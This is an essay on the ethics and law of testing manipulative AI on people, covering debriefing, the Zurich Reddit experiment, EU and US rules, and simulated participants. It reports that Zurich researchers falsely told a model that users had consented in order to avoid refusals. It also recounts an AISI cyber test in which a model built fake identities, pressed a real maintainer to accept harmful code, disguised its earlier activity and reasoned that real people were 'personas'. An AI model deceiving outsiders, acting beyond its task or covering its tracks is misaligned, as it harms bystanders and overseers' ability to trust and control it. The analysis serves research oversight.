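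Researchers should at least warn participants before the study that they may become attached to the AI, and tell them when they will lose access to it. Kirk and colleagues' participants must have known that the end was coming, since their sadness rose in the last week. After the final tasks, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. Participants who had talked to the AI for a month were twice as likely to say goodbye as those who had talked to it once.

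The researchers offered the goodbye to measure attachment, but it was also a considerate way to finish. A team that doesn't need the measurement could pay people for the extra minutes. But a farewell won't suit everyone. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Participants have a weaker claim to keep the AI than people in a drug trial, who may reasonably ask to stay on a treatment that is working. Kirk and colleagues found no health benefit from a warm AI, and more conversations might only deepen the attachment. A more likely problem is that participants will look for a replacement. By the end of the month, those with a warm version rated themselves about 6 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future. Researchers should tell participants about this effect,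 so that anyone who later wants to download a companion app knows that the study may be part of the reason.

People who believed that the AI was human are owed more than this. The debriefing itself causes their loss, so a researcher should give them the news in person or by phone and leave time for questions. The researchers who built the companion called Day did this in interviews, even though their participants already knew that it was an AI. Participants should also be told who has read their messages, because they may have confided in the AI as a friend before learning that it was a research instrument.

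Above all, researchers should check on participants later. Kirk and colleagues surveyed people a month after their last contact with the AI, but only the group who had talked to it once, to provide a comparison for the main trial. They took their final measurements of the four-week group before the AI disappeared, so we don't know how people felt a month after losing a daily companion. Smith and colleagues write that researchers must choose tests that do no long-term harm to users, but nobody can tell whether a test meets that standard without contacting the participants again.

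### The protections compared

In this table, "not reported" means that the researchers do not mention the protection in their paper's main text. They may still have provided it.

| | Akbulut and colleagues | Sabour and colleagues | Gressel and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues (four-week group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of exposure** | One conversation of at least five exchanges | Three conversations of at least ten turns | Seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each partner | Four weeks, 5 to 10 minutes every weekday |
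| **What was hidden** | The AI's aim, and the fact that the charities, funds and supplements were invented | The AI's aim and the real purpose of the study | That one partner was an AI, and that both followed scammers' tactics | Full research aims explained only at the end; what participants knew beforehand not reported |
| **Consent** | Not reported | Participants believed the study was about personalised AI assistance; wording of consent not reported | Informed consent, with notice that the researchers could not disclose everything | Informed consent; wording not reported |
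| **Screening for vulnerability** | Not reported | Excluded people with health conditions or in treatment | Checked for severe distress | Not reported |
| **Live monitoring** | Not reported | Not reported | Keyword alerts, staff reading chats twice a day, and rules for stopping | A button for participants to report harm |
| **Debriefing** | Video, text and compulsory quiz | Immediate explanation, with the best choice for each problem | Immediate scripted explanation, with the option to delete data | Educational material every week, then a full explanation and advice |
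| **Later follow-up** | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

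## What happened when AI tests reached people who had not agreed to take part?

The volunteers who texted a fake software engineer or gave money to an invented charity had at least signed up for a study, but in two other cases AI systems deceived people who had not. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit to test whether the comments could change people's minds. In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing for hacking skills used false accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, although nobody had asked it to.

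### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Someone posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply makes that person reconsider, they award it a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of who persuaded whom.

The researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, describe their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software first filtered out posts that could be answered only with knowledge of events after 2023. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three treatments, balancing them for topic and reading difficulty. In the generic treatment, the AI received only the post. In the personalised treatment, it could also use guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate AI had made from their last 100 posts and comments. The third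 treatment used a model that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

For every post, the AI wrote 16 replies, and another AI picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account that looked like an ordinary member's then posted the winning reply after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher read each comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

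The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. According to the forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The researchers also falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably did this because models sometimes refuse to profile people who haven't agreed to it. If so, they had noticed the consent problem and used a statement they knew was false to get around it.

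### Were the comments six times as persuasive as people?

The personalised comments won a delta 18.0% of the time, the generic ones 16.8%, and those from the specially trained model 9.0%. Comments by human members won one 2.7% of the time, so the AI did three to six times as well. The personalised comments also had a higher success rate than about 99% of individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and than 98% of the "experts" among them, who had earned at least 30 deltas.

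Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the true gap may be smaller. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. People may be more likely to delete their posts when the discussion goes badly, and few commenters win deltas on such posts. It is unclear from the abstract whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts. If it doesn't, and if the 583 excluded posts were spread evenly over the treatments and produced no deltas, the AI's rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%. Those rates would be one and a half to three times the human rate of 2.7%, instead of three to six times.

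The human figure is also an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote only a couple of lines, whereas the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. The comparison with experts is fairer in this respect, and the AI still did very well. Replying early also helps, but the researchers report that their results held up when they accounted for timing.

The invented identities are a more serious problem. Most people who argue about sexual violence on Reddit are not trauma counsellors and would be ashamed to pose as one. No treatment in the experiment barred the AI from inventing a life story, so nobody can tell how many deltas it earned with its arguments and how many with false testimony. The result is still relevant to what a propagandist could achieve, since a propagandist would lie too, but it is weaker evidence that AI argues better than people do.

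A delta may also reflect very little change of mind, since some members award one for a point they hadn't considered and go on thinking much as before. The researchers did not ask anyone about their views later.

The comparison between personalised and generic comments doesn't depend on the human figure. The personalised comments did barely better, and the margins of error overlap almost completely (13% to 25% for personalised, 12% to 23% for generic). To personalise comments, the researchers had inferred strangers' ethnicity and politics from their posting history, and they got no measurable benefit from it.

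### An ethics committee without the power to refuse

According to the abstract, the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study, but the university later described the committee's role differently. It said the committee had reviewed a project of four studies in 2024, one of which would use AI in online forums. The committee called that study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its assessments were recommendations with no legal force, and the researchers were responsible for what they did next.

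The researchers informed nobody, and the forum had a rule against AI-generated comments. According to the moderators, the researchers also told the committee they would use arguments based on people's values, then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

Unlike the committees in the Facebook and Linux cases, Zurich's reviewed the experiment beforehand. It identified the two problems that later caused the outcry, but had no power to make the researchers address them.

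The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. They also complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. A faculty ethics commission replied that it had investigated and formally warned the lead researcher. According to Retraction Watch, the university told the moderators it had no power to block publication. It added that the project "yields important insights" and that risks such as trauma "are minimal", so suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

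Reddit was much angrier. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment deeply wrong morally and legally, and said the company would make formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university promised an internal investigation, and its committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on them.

Withholding the paper denied the researchers a reward for breaking the rules, which may discourage others. It did not help the people they had deceived, and it removed much of the social benefit that was supposed to justify the deception. But copies of the abstract were already circulating, and the full paper would probably not have settled how persuasive AI is, because of the doubts about deleted posts and invented identities.

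### The researchers' defence

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that a study of this kind was crucial. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed. This weakens the evidence from those experiments and from most studies of manipulative AI that obtained consent. The researchers also argued that r/ChangeMyView was an ethical place to do the work, since its members ask for arguments against their own views.

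The members had asked for arguments from other people, though, and they relied on what those people said about themselves. Someone who softens her opinion after hearing from a rape survivor is responding sensibly to evidence, but here the evidence was false, and thinking harder would not have helped her. The invented Black opponent of Black Lives Matter misled readers about a group as well as an individual, because he seemed to show what some Black people think.

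The researchers also argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Labeling every comment probably would have, but that doesn't explain why they didn't ask the moderators. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first, and pointed to a list of studies it had taken part in. The moderators might well have refused this one, but as a Retraction Watch reader commented, expecting a refusal is not an acceptable reason for not asking.

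The Zurich team could have gained much of the same knowledge in other ways. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. The team could also have used authorised deception, inviting members to join a study lasting several months and telling them that some of the replies they received might not be what they seemed. Both methods are less realistic than the secret experiment. The researchers should weigh the wrong of deceiving people against that extra realism, but they defended the study as though the only alternative were learning nothing about AI persuasion.

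Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and rejected the claim that it was low risk. Her judgment seems too harsh if the comparison includes Tuskegee. But the university's assurance that the risks were minimal is no better founded, because nobody had asked the users how they were. The researchers checked each comment themselves, but this is little reassurance because they let through a fake counsellor in whom an abuse victim might have confided.

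Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum itself. It works only if members believe they are talking to people, and she asked whether they still would. Some Retraction Watch readers thought Reddit was already full of bots and members had been too trusting. They may be right, in which case some of the lost trust was misplaced. But that didn't entitle the researchers to add more bots, and the volunteer moderators had to deal with the consequences.

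### A hacking test that reached a stranger

In July 2026, AISI was studying how well new AI models can hack, not how well they persuade. It tests this by setting them exercises in small, purpose-built networks, and in this exercise a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking.

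In 10 of the runs, models took action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the worst run. After failing to solve the exercise by permitted means, Mythos 5 looked for outside software that the target network might be using and chose a project whose developers had no link to the test. It submitted a harmful change to the project's code and created several false identities, which it used to press the maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look innocent and wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer never accepted the code, and a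 member of the public who distrusted it opened it safely in an isolated system.

Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, which made the exercise nearly impossible to complete within the rules. But AISI found that models also targeted outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

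### "Personas"

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Constantin quotes Anthropic calling this "a serious failure of alignment". AISI's post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, accompanied a long technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

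In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The technical report deals mainly with whether this was an honest mistake. To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment just before the attack, with a simulated internet, and edited the model's summary of its work so far. The edits added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

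With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still went ahead with the attack in all 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked it directly in the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The model also had poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because every faulty argument they catalogued favoured continuing the task.

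They admit that the diagnosis depends on what the model wrote about itself, which may not reveal what drove its behaviour. Either way, if a model can reason that a stranger is part of the exercise, evaluators can't rely on it to detect when it has left the exercise.

In the Zurich experiment, the researchers falsely told a model that the Reddit users had consented. The falsehood at AISI was similar, but there the model itself came up with the claim that the maintainer was not real.

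### Deceiving people and failing to protect them

Unlike Dana, the Reddit users did not know there was a study. A researcher had read every false statement the AI made to them, so the Zurich team is as responsible for the AI that posed as a counsellor as Milgram was for the accountant who pretended to receive shocks.

Nobody at AISI chose to deceive the maintainer, and an ethics committee would have had little reason to review a test that was not supposed to involve outsiders. The complaint against AISI is that it was careless. It had asked a very capable model to break into a network, with its filters off and with internet access, while nobody was watching live. AISI accepts much of this, saying that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. It also says it did not foresee that a model would direct its actions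 at real people. The false identities may have been hard to predict, but some kind of attack on an outside system was plausible.

Deliberate deception is usually a worse wrong than carelessness because it uses people as research material, but carelessness can do more damage. The Zurich comments could mislead the people who read them, whereas harmful code in a public project can reach everyone who installs it. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and it credits alert people.

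In August, the institute wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", and that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. By October, AISI (2026) was making the stronger claim that "no real-world harm was caused". Both statements seem to leave out the maintainer, who had to deal with a hostile contribution and a group of invented people pressing for it. The AI wasted a volunteer's time, which is as much a harm as when the researchers in the Linux study did it.

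### What the people affected were owed

The Zurich researchers knew whom they were going to study, so they owed those people a chance to refuse. After failing to give them one, they owed each person an explanation of which reply came from an AI, which parts of that reply were made up, and what the software had inferred about them. They had the usernames of everyone whose post they had answered, so they could have written to each person directly and offered to delete the data. The moderators' announcement was a poor substitute because it would not reach people who had stopped visiting the forum.

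Even individual messages would not have reached people who read a discussion without joining in, and researchers can't debrief readers they can't identify. Researchers should therefore keep false personal testimony off public forums, however useful the experiment.

AISI could not have asked for consent because it did not know whom the model would pick, but it had a duty to strangers to contain the model beforehand. It could have limited which parts of the internet the model could reach, checked that the exercise was solvable, told the model to leave outsiders alone, and had a person or software ready to stop it. AISI has since begun building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it now requires staff to justify internet access. Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

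AISI behaved much better afterwards than the Zurich team did. The behaviour started on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users involved and remove what the model had left behind. It also contacted others affected, published an account within a week, and arranged for an outside organisation, METR, to review the incident.

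Developers also have to look for people they may have harmed without noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January 2026, until August, so the people affected waited more than six months to hear about it. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

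The maintainer's privacy needs protecting as well. The replays used details of a real person's profile and project, and AISI shared the records with Anthropic and METR. Only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could see the full versions, while others got copies with sensitive information removed. Limiting access was sensible, but someone who never agreed to be in the original test has a good claim to be asked before their details are used in the next one.

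The surest protection is to leave real people out of the tests. Järviniemi and colleagues later tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios, with every website and person simulated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did.

This made the tests less realistic. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were genuine. The newer Anthropic models were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Anthropic suggests that better training may explain their improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test. Until someone determines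 why the models improved, evaluators shouldn't loosen their controls on the grounds that newer models seem safer.

When a simulation isn't convincing enough, researchers could recruit the people whom an AI might try to deceive. They could pay software maintainers who agree that some of the contributions they receive over the next six months may come from a malicious AI. Reddit users could agree to something similar about replies. The researchers would have to restrict the AI to those volunteers. Some volunteers would be warier than usual, but six months is long enough for most people to stop thinking about the experiment on an ordinary working day.

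## Which rules bind those who test manipulative AI on people today?

The legal limits on a manipulation test depend mostly on who runs it and who pays. An American university spending federal money needs an ethics committee's approval or a decision that the study is exempt, but an American AI company paying for the same test itself usually needs neither. A government institute's duties vary by country. A university in the European Union must mainly follow national rules, its funders' requirements and data protection law, because the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to most scientific research.

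### American universities

The Common Rule covers research on people that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. It also covers research by federal employees and research abroad, according to the Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*

Whether a project counts as human subjects research depends on two definitions. UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person whom the researcher intervenes or interacts with to obtain information about them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses.

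A study of manipulative AI easily meets both definitions, because the chatbot tries to change what a participant thinks and the researchers record whether it worked. Unlike the Linux researchers, a team that measures whether Dana changed her mind can't claim to be studying only a process.

A committee may find that a study meeting the definitions is exempt from full review, as MIT's did with the conspiracy experiments. If the study isn't exempt, the committee must approve it and may relax the consent requirements only under the conditions on minimal risk and participants' welfare described earlier.

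Federal oversight of privately funded university research has shrunk. Universities that take research money from HHS, the US health department, must file a written promise to follow the rules. The form used to have a box that extended this promise to all their research, whoever paid for it. If a university ticked it, the department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) could investigate a study funded by, say, an AI company.

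In March 2026, OHRP removed the box on its assurance form that let institutions commit to applying the Common Rule to all their research, regardless of funding. Universities may still do this as internal policy, but OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement* states that the office will not oversee research covered only by such a policy. The office gave reducing "unnecessary burden" as one reason for the change. More than 12,500 institutions had active agreements in early 2025, but only two people commented during the official consultation. One warned that the change could affect which protections apply under state law, for example in Virginia.

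A participant in a company-funded study may notice no difference, because the same university committee will often review it. But if the committee makes a bad decision, a federal office may not have the power to investigate.

### Private companies

A company that pays for its own research is normally outside the Common Rule, as Facebook was in 2012, but it must follow the rule for research that a participating agency funds. If it is testing a medical product, such as a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, the Food and Drug Administration's separate rules on consent and ethics review can apply regardless of who pays. State law can also cover research that federal law does not. Maryland, for instance, requires research on people there to follow the federal standards, whoever funds it.

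Even without the funding limit, some company tests would fall outside the Common Rule because they might not count as research. The revised rule doesn't define "generalizable knowledge", as Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College points out in its guidance, and UT Tyler's *Key Definitions* leaves the meaning to individual committees. Suppose a company gives half its customers a chatbot that flatters them and the other half one that doesn't, to see which group renews its subscriptions. The company can say it only wants to improve one product. If it tests whether flattery weakens people's judgement and offers the results to other researchers, it will find it much harder to deny that it is doing research.

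By that standard, Google DeepMind's experiments were clearly research. Akbulut and colleagues present their method as a contribution to best practice for the field, and have made their testing materials public. If Google paid for the work itself, the Common Rule did not apply, even though the experiments were research rather than product tests.

Under this definition, a company that uses a manipulative technique to learn something useful to everyone looks more like a researcher than one that uses it to sell subscriptions. Oddly, the first company therefore seems to need more scrutiny. The person talking to the chatbot faces the same risks either way, and arguably gets less in return when the company keeps the results to itself.

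A company that works with a university's staff can come under that university's committee. The conspiracy experiments, for example, involved several universities and FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, according to Costello and colleagues. OHRP supplies standard agreements that let one institution rely on another's committee, or let a university extend its federal promise to an outside collaborator.

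But whether a university reviews a study can depend on how the work is divided. HHS generally treats a university as engaged in research on people when its staff interact with participants to collect data, obtain their consent, or receive private information that identifies them. If a company holds all the conversations and sends professors only anonymous results, the university may conclude that it has nothing to review. Cornell reasoned similarly about the Facebook experiment.

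### What changed in Washington in 2025 and 2026

The text of the Common Rule has not changed since the revision that took effect in 2018, but the government has cut back the bodies that interpret and enforce it.

On 31 March 2025, HHS closed its expert advisory committee on research with people, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee*. The committee had produced the 2017 guide to exempting deceptive studies. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that the committee's members were volunteers and that their recent work had included guidance on AI in such research.

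OHRP also shrank. The campaign group Public Citizen reported that the office had about 10 staff, down from about 40 at full strength, and had never had the resources to inspect many committees. OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job after about six months. *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had just arranged funding for someone to study whether parts of the 2018 revision were based on evidence. The office still exists, and in June 2026 HHS said it investigates written reports of rule-breaking "at OHRP's discretion" and carries out some routine checks.

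Despite these cuts, federally funded teams still need approval from local committees, which handle routine reviews. But people outside the university are now less likely to notice a poor decision. Committees also have less help with new questions, such as whether a month with a manipulative AI companion is riskier than daily life. Two universities could reasonably give opposite answers, and the national committee that might have settled the matter no longer exists.

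HHS may loosen the rule as well. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the department says it is considering a revision that would exempt more low-risk research and let researchers make small changes to approved studies more easily. Wider exemptions could cover more short online experiments with chatbots, depending on how the department defines low risk.

Gill (2026) writes in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that the plans may also affect the term "undue influence". In research ethics, the term means improper pressure on someone to take part, as when a boss recruits employees. It would be relevant to a study in which a companion chatbot urges its user not to drop out. Gill, a strong critic of the administration, presents the plans as a favour to private industry. That is speculative, because HHS had not published a proposed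 rule by 20 September 2026, and companies that fund their own studies are mostly outside the current rule.

In March 2026, however, the NIH adopted the Common Rule's definition of an "intervention", which includes manipulating a person or their surroundings for research. SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026) reports that more NIH-funded studies must therefore register publicly and report their results, but it also finds the agency's recent policies hard to reconcile. Registration makes it harder to hide a study that went badly, but it doesn't protect participants while the study is running.

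The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) discusses whether people are protected well enough when researchers use their private information to build AI, and notes that AI makes it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data. This matters for manipulation studies too, because someone who confides in a chatbot for a month may be recognisable without a name. But these privacy concerns don't cover what the chatbot does to people during the study.

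### Government institutes

The main American government body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) lists Commerce among the departments that adopted the revised rule, so the centre's staff would need to follow it if they ran a manipulation study on volunteers.

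The rules exclude operational work in support of national security or intelligence, which does not count as research. An agency could plausibly use this exclusion to test whether a foreign government's chatbot can win the trust of American officials. Such a test could put people under much more pressure than Dana faced, and the agency itself would decide whether the exclusion applied.

Britain has no general equivalent of the Common Rule. Its laws require ethics review for certain kinds of health research, such as drug trials, but not for every psychology experiment. Institutions and funders fill much of the gap with their own policies. The four-week companion trial run by AISI and Oxford had approval from two ethics bodies, but a similar institute could choose a weaker review process without necessarily breaking a law on research.

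### What the EU's AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits selling, supplying or using AI systems that work through subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system aims to distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

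Dana's session would probably not break this law. The chatbot used manipulative techniques and may have changed her decision, but she risked only a small bonus. A month-long study that encouraged a depressed participant to give up treatment would be much more likely to break it, even if the participant had signed a consent form.

The Act also excludes much research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that builds a manipulative chatbot for one experiment has a good claim to this exemption. Its claim is weaker if it uses a commercial chatbot because, according to the Act's introduction, other AI systems remain covered when researchers use them.

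Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, which helps companies most. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices allow developers to experiment with techniques that would be illegal in a consumer product. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

### Consent for tests in the real world

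The Act defines a real-world test as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An experiment with imaginary money on a survey website looks more like a simulation, while releasing a sales chatbot to real customers for a month would be closer to a real-world test.

Articles 60 and 61 contain the most detailed protections. Under Article 60, a developer must send a testing plan to the national authority that supervises AI products and get its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. Tests may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. Qualified people must oversee the tests, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. Participants can leave at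 any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted.

Article 61 requires informed consent before the test starts. Developers must tell participants about the test's nature and objectives, any inconvenience it may cause, how long it will last, and their right to refuse or leave. The article does not provide for authorised deception. A developer who hid a test's aim until afterwards would therefore have trouble complying, whereas an American committee can sometimes approve such a plan. Article 60 has an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would prevent the test, but no similar exception for psychology.

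However, these two articles cover only the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex to the Act, which include AI for selecting job applicants, marking students, judging whether people can repay loans, and influencing how people vote. Dana's investment chatbot does not clearly fit the list, but a chatbot intended to win votes does, so a company testing one on real voters would have to tell them what the test was for. The strictest consent rules therefore apply to political manipulation but not to most commercial or emotional manipulation.

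Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 60 and 61 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, but not these two articles.

### European universities

The AI Act is often the least important set of rules for a university in the EU. No EU law requires an ethics committee to approve every behavioural experiment. Countries and universities set their own requirements for ethics review, and researchers with EU grants must also pass the funder's ethics checks.

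The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies whether or not the AI Act does. It requires researchers to have a legal basis for using personal data and gives extra protection to information about health, ethnicity and political opinions. It makes some allowances for research, but a team in the EU that repeated the Reddit experiment would have to justify guessing strangers' politics from their old posts. The University of Zurich is outside the EU and is subject first to Swiss rules, under which its ethics committee could only advise.

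### A reason to run more of these studies

The AI Act restricts manipulation but also encourages companies to measure it. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to the public. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do so. Every signatory must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

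The code lets signatories use methods other than experiments on people, such as simulations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to bring out a system's harmful behaviour). These methods mostly show what a model will say, but developers also need to know whether those words manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues add that a harm too small to matter much to one person could be serious for a society if an AI repeats it millions of times. Researchers need many participants to detect such small effects.

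So developers have a growing legal reason to run large manipulation studies, but the Act does not generally require an ethics committee to review them.

### Committees that companies set up themselves

Some companies have created their own review committees. After the outcry over its news feed experiment, Facebook set up an internal review process, which two employees described in a law journal in 2016. Managers could approve routine proposals, and a group of staff with expertise in areas such as law, policy and research considered the more sensitive ones.

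Google DeepMind ran its manipulation experiments under its Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which Akbulut and colleagues describe as an internal review board chaired by independent academics. They do not explain who appoints or pays the chairs, who the other members are, or whether the committee can refuse or stop a study. Readers can examine the published test materials but not the committee's reasons for accepting them.

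The Common Rule requires a committee to have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other connection to the institution. The university usually appoints the members and has its own interest in grants and publications, so they are not fully independent. But university officials may not approve a study that the committee has rejected, which makes its rejections binding rather than advisory.

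There are good arguments for reviewing studies inside the company. Developers release new models every few weeks, so a university committee that takes two months might approve a test of a model the company has already replaced. An internal committee can also see unreleased models, hidden instructions and the results of earlier tests. It may know, for example, that a model tends to discuss suicide even when instructed not to, which an outside reviewer reading a written plan could easily miss.

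The committee's members may depend on the company whose work they judge. Demanding another month of safety checks just before a major launch could have delayed the early results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro. Employees might hesitate to hold up their colleagues' work, and outside members might worry about not being invited back. Nothing suggests that such concerns influenced the committee at Google DeepMind, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

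Independent academics are useful as committee chairs because they have careers elsewhere and can resign. They are less useful if the company can replace them at will or if a confidentiality agreement would stop them from explaining why they left. A company could easily answer most of these doubts, without revealing anything about an unreleased model, by publishing the committee's membership and powers and the number of studies it has rejected or changed.

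## Which of the old safeguards carry over to manipulative AI, and what must be added?

Most of the safeguards that psychologists developed for deceptive experiments still make sense when an AI does the deceiving, but few work unchanged. Outside review and screening need the least adjustment. An approved script no longer limits what participants hear, because the AI writes its own replies, and the right to leave does little to protect people who don't notice the manipulation. Before choosing safeguards, researchers should ask whether they need to experiment on people at all.

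### Can simulated people take the participants' place?

A language model can play both the manipulator and the participant. Thousands of these conversations cost little, and researchers can try instructions that would be unacceptable with a real person. Akbulut and colleagues ran such simulations alongside their experiments at Google DeepMind, varying how much the simulated participants knew about a policy and how strongly they resisted advice.

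When the AI was instructed to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. When it had only a hidden aim, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. They also note that they could give the AI more aggressive instructions when no real person would read the replies, which may explain some of the gap. A team that relied on the simulations would have thought the AI used manipulative tactics on people more than twice as often as it did.

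Simulations are even less reliable for finding out whether manipulation works. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments on those topics. Six language models then tried to predict each person's final view. When the models were given the person's real starting view, the predictions of five of the six had no overall bias in either direction. But the simulated people changed their views more often than the real ones, and by smaller amounts. All six models failed when they also had to make up the starting views.

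A simulation can therefore get the average change about right and still miss the few people whose views change a lot. Researchers could improve the predictions by surveying real people about their starting views, which imposes much less on them than a manipulative conversation does.

Letting a model read the whole conversation doesn't help much either. Shen and colleagues gave four models the transcripts of their participants' chats and asked how far each person's belief had moved. The best, GPT-4o, was wrong by an average of 14.3 points on a 100-point scale. Beliefs had moved by about 16 points on average, so guessing that nobody had changed their mind would have been almost as accurate. Newer models may do better, but in Pohl and colleagues' tests, newer and more capable models did not always predict better.

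Simulated users are becoming more realistic. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a user searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Rewriting its instructions did not make it behave like a real user, but retraining it did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) scored simulators on how closely they resembled real users, and the best got 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents a specially trained simulator but still describes the remaining gap as significant. All three papers concern ordinary tasks, and a model could learn to write like a real customer long before it responds to guilt or flattery as a real customer would.

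Written benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for a model, can't measure effects on people at all.

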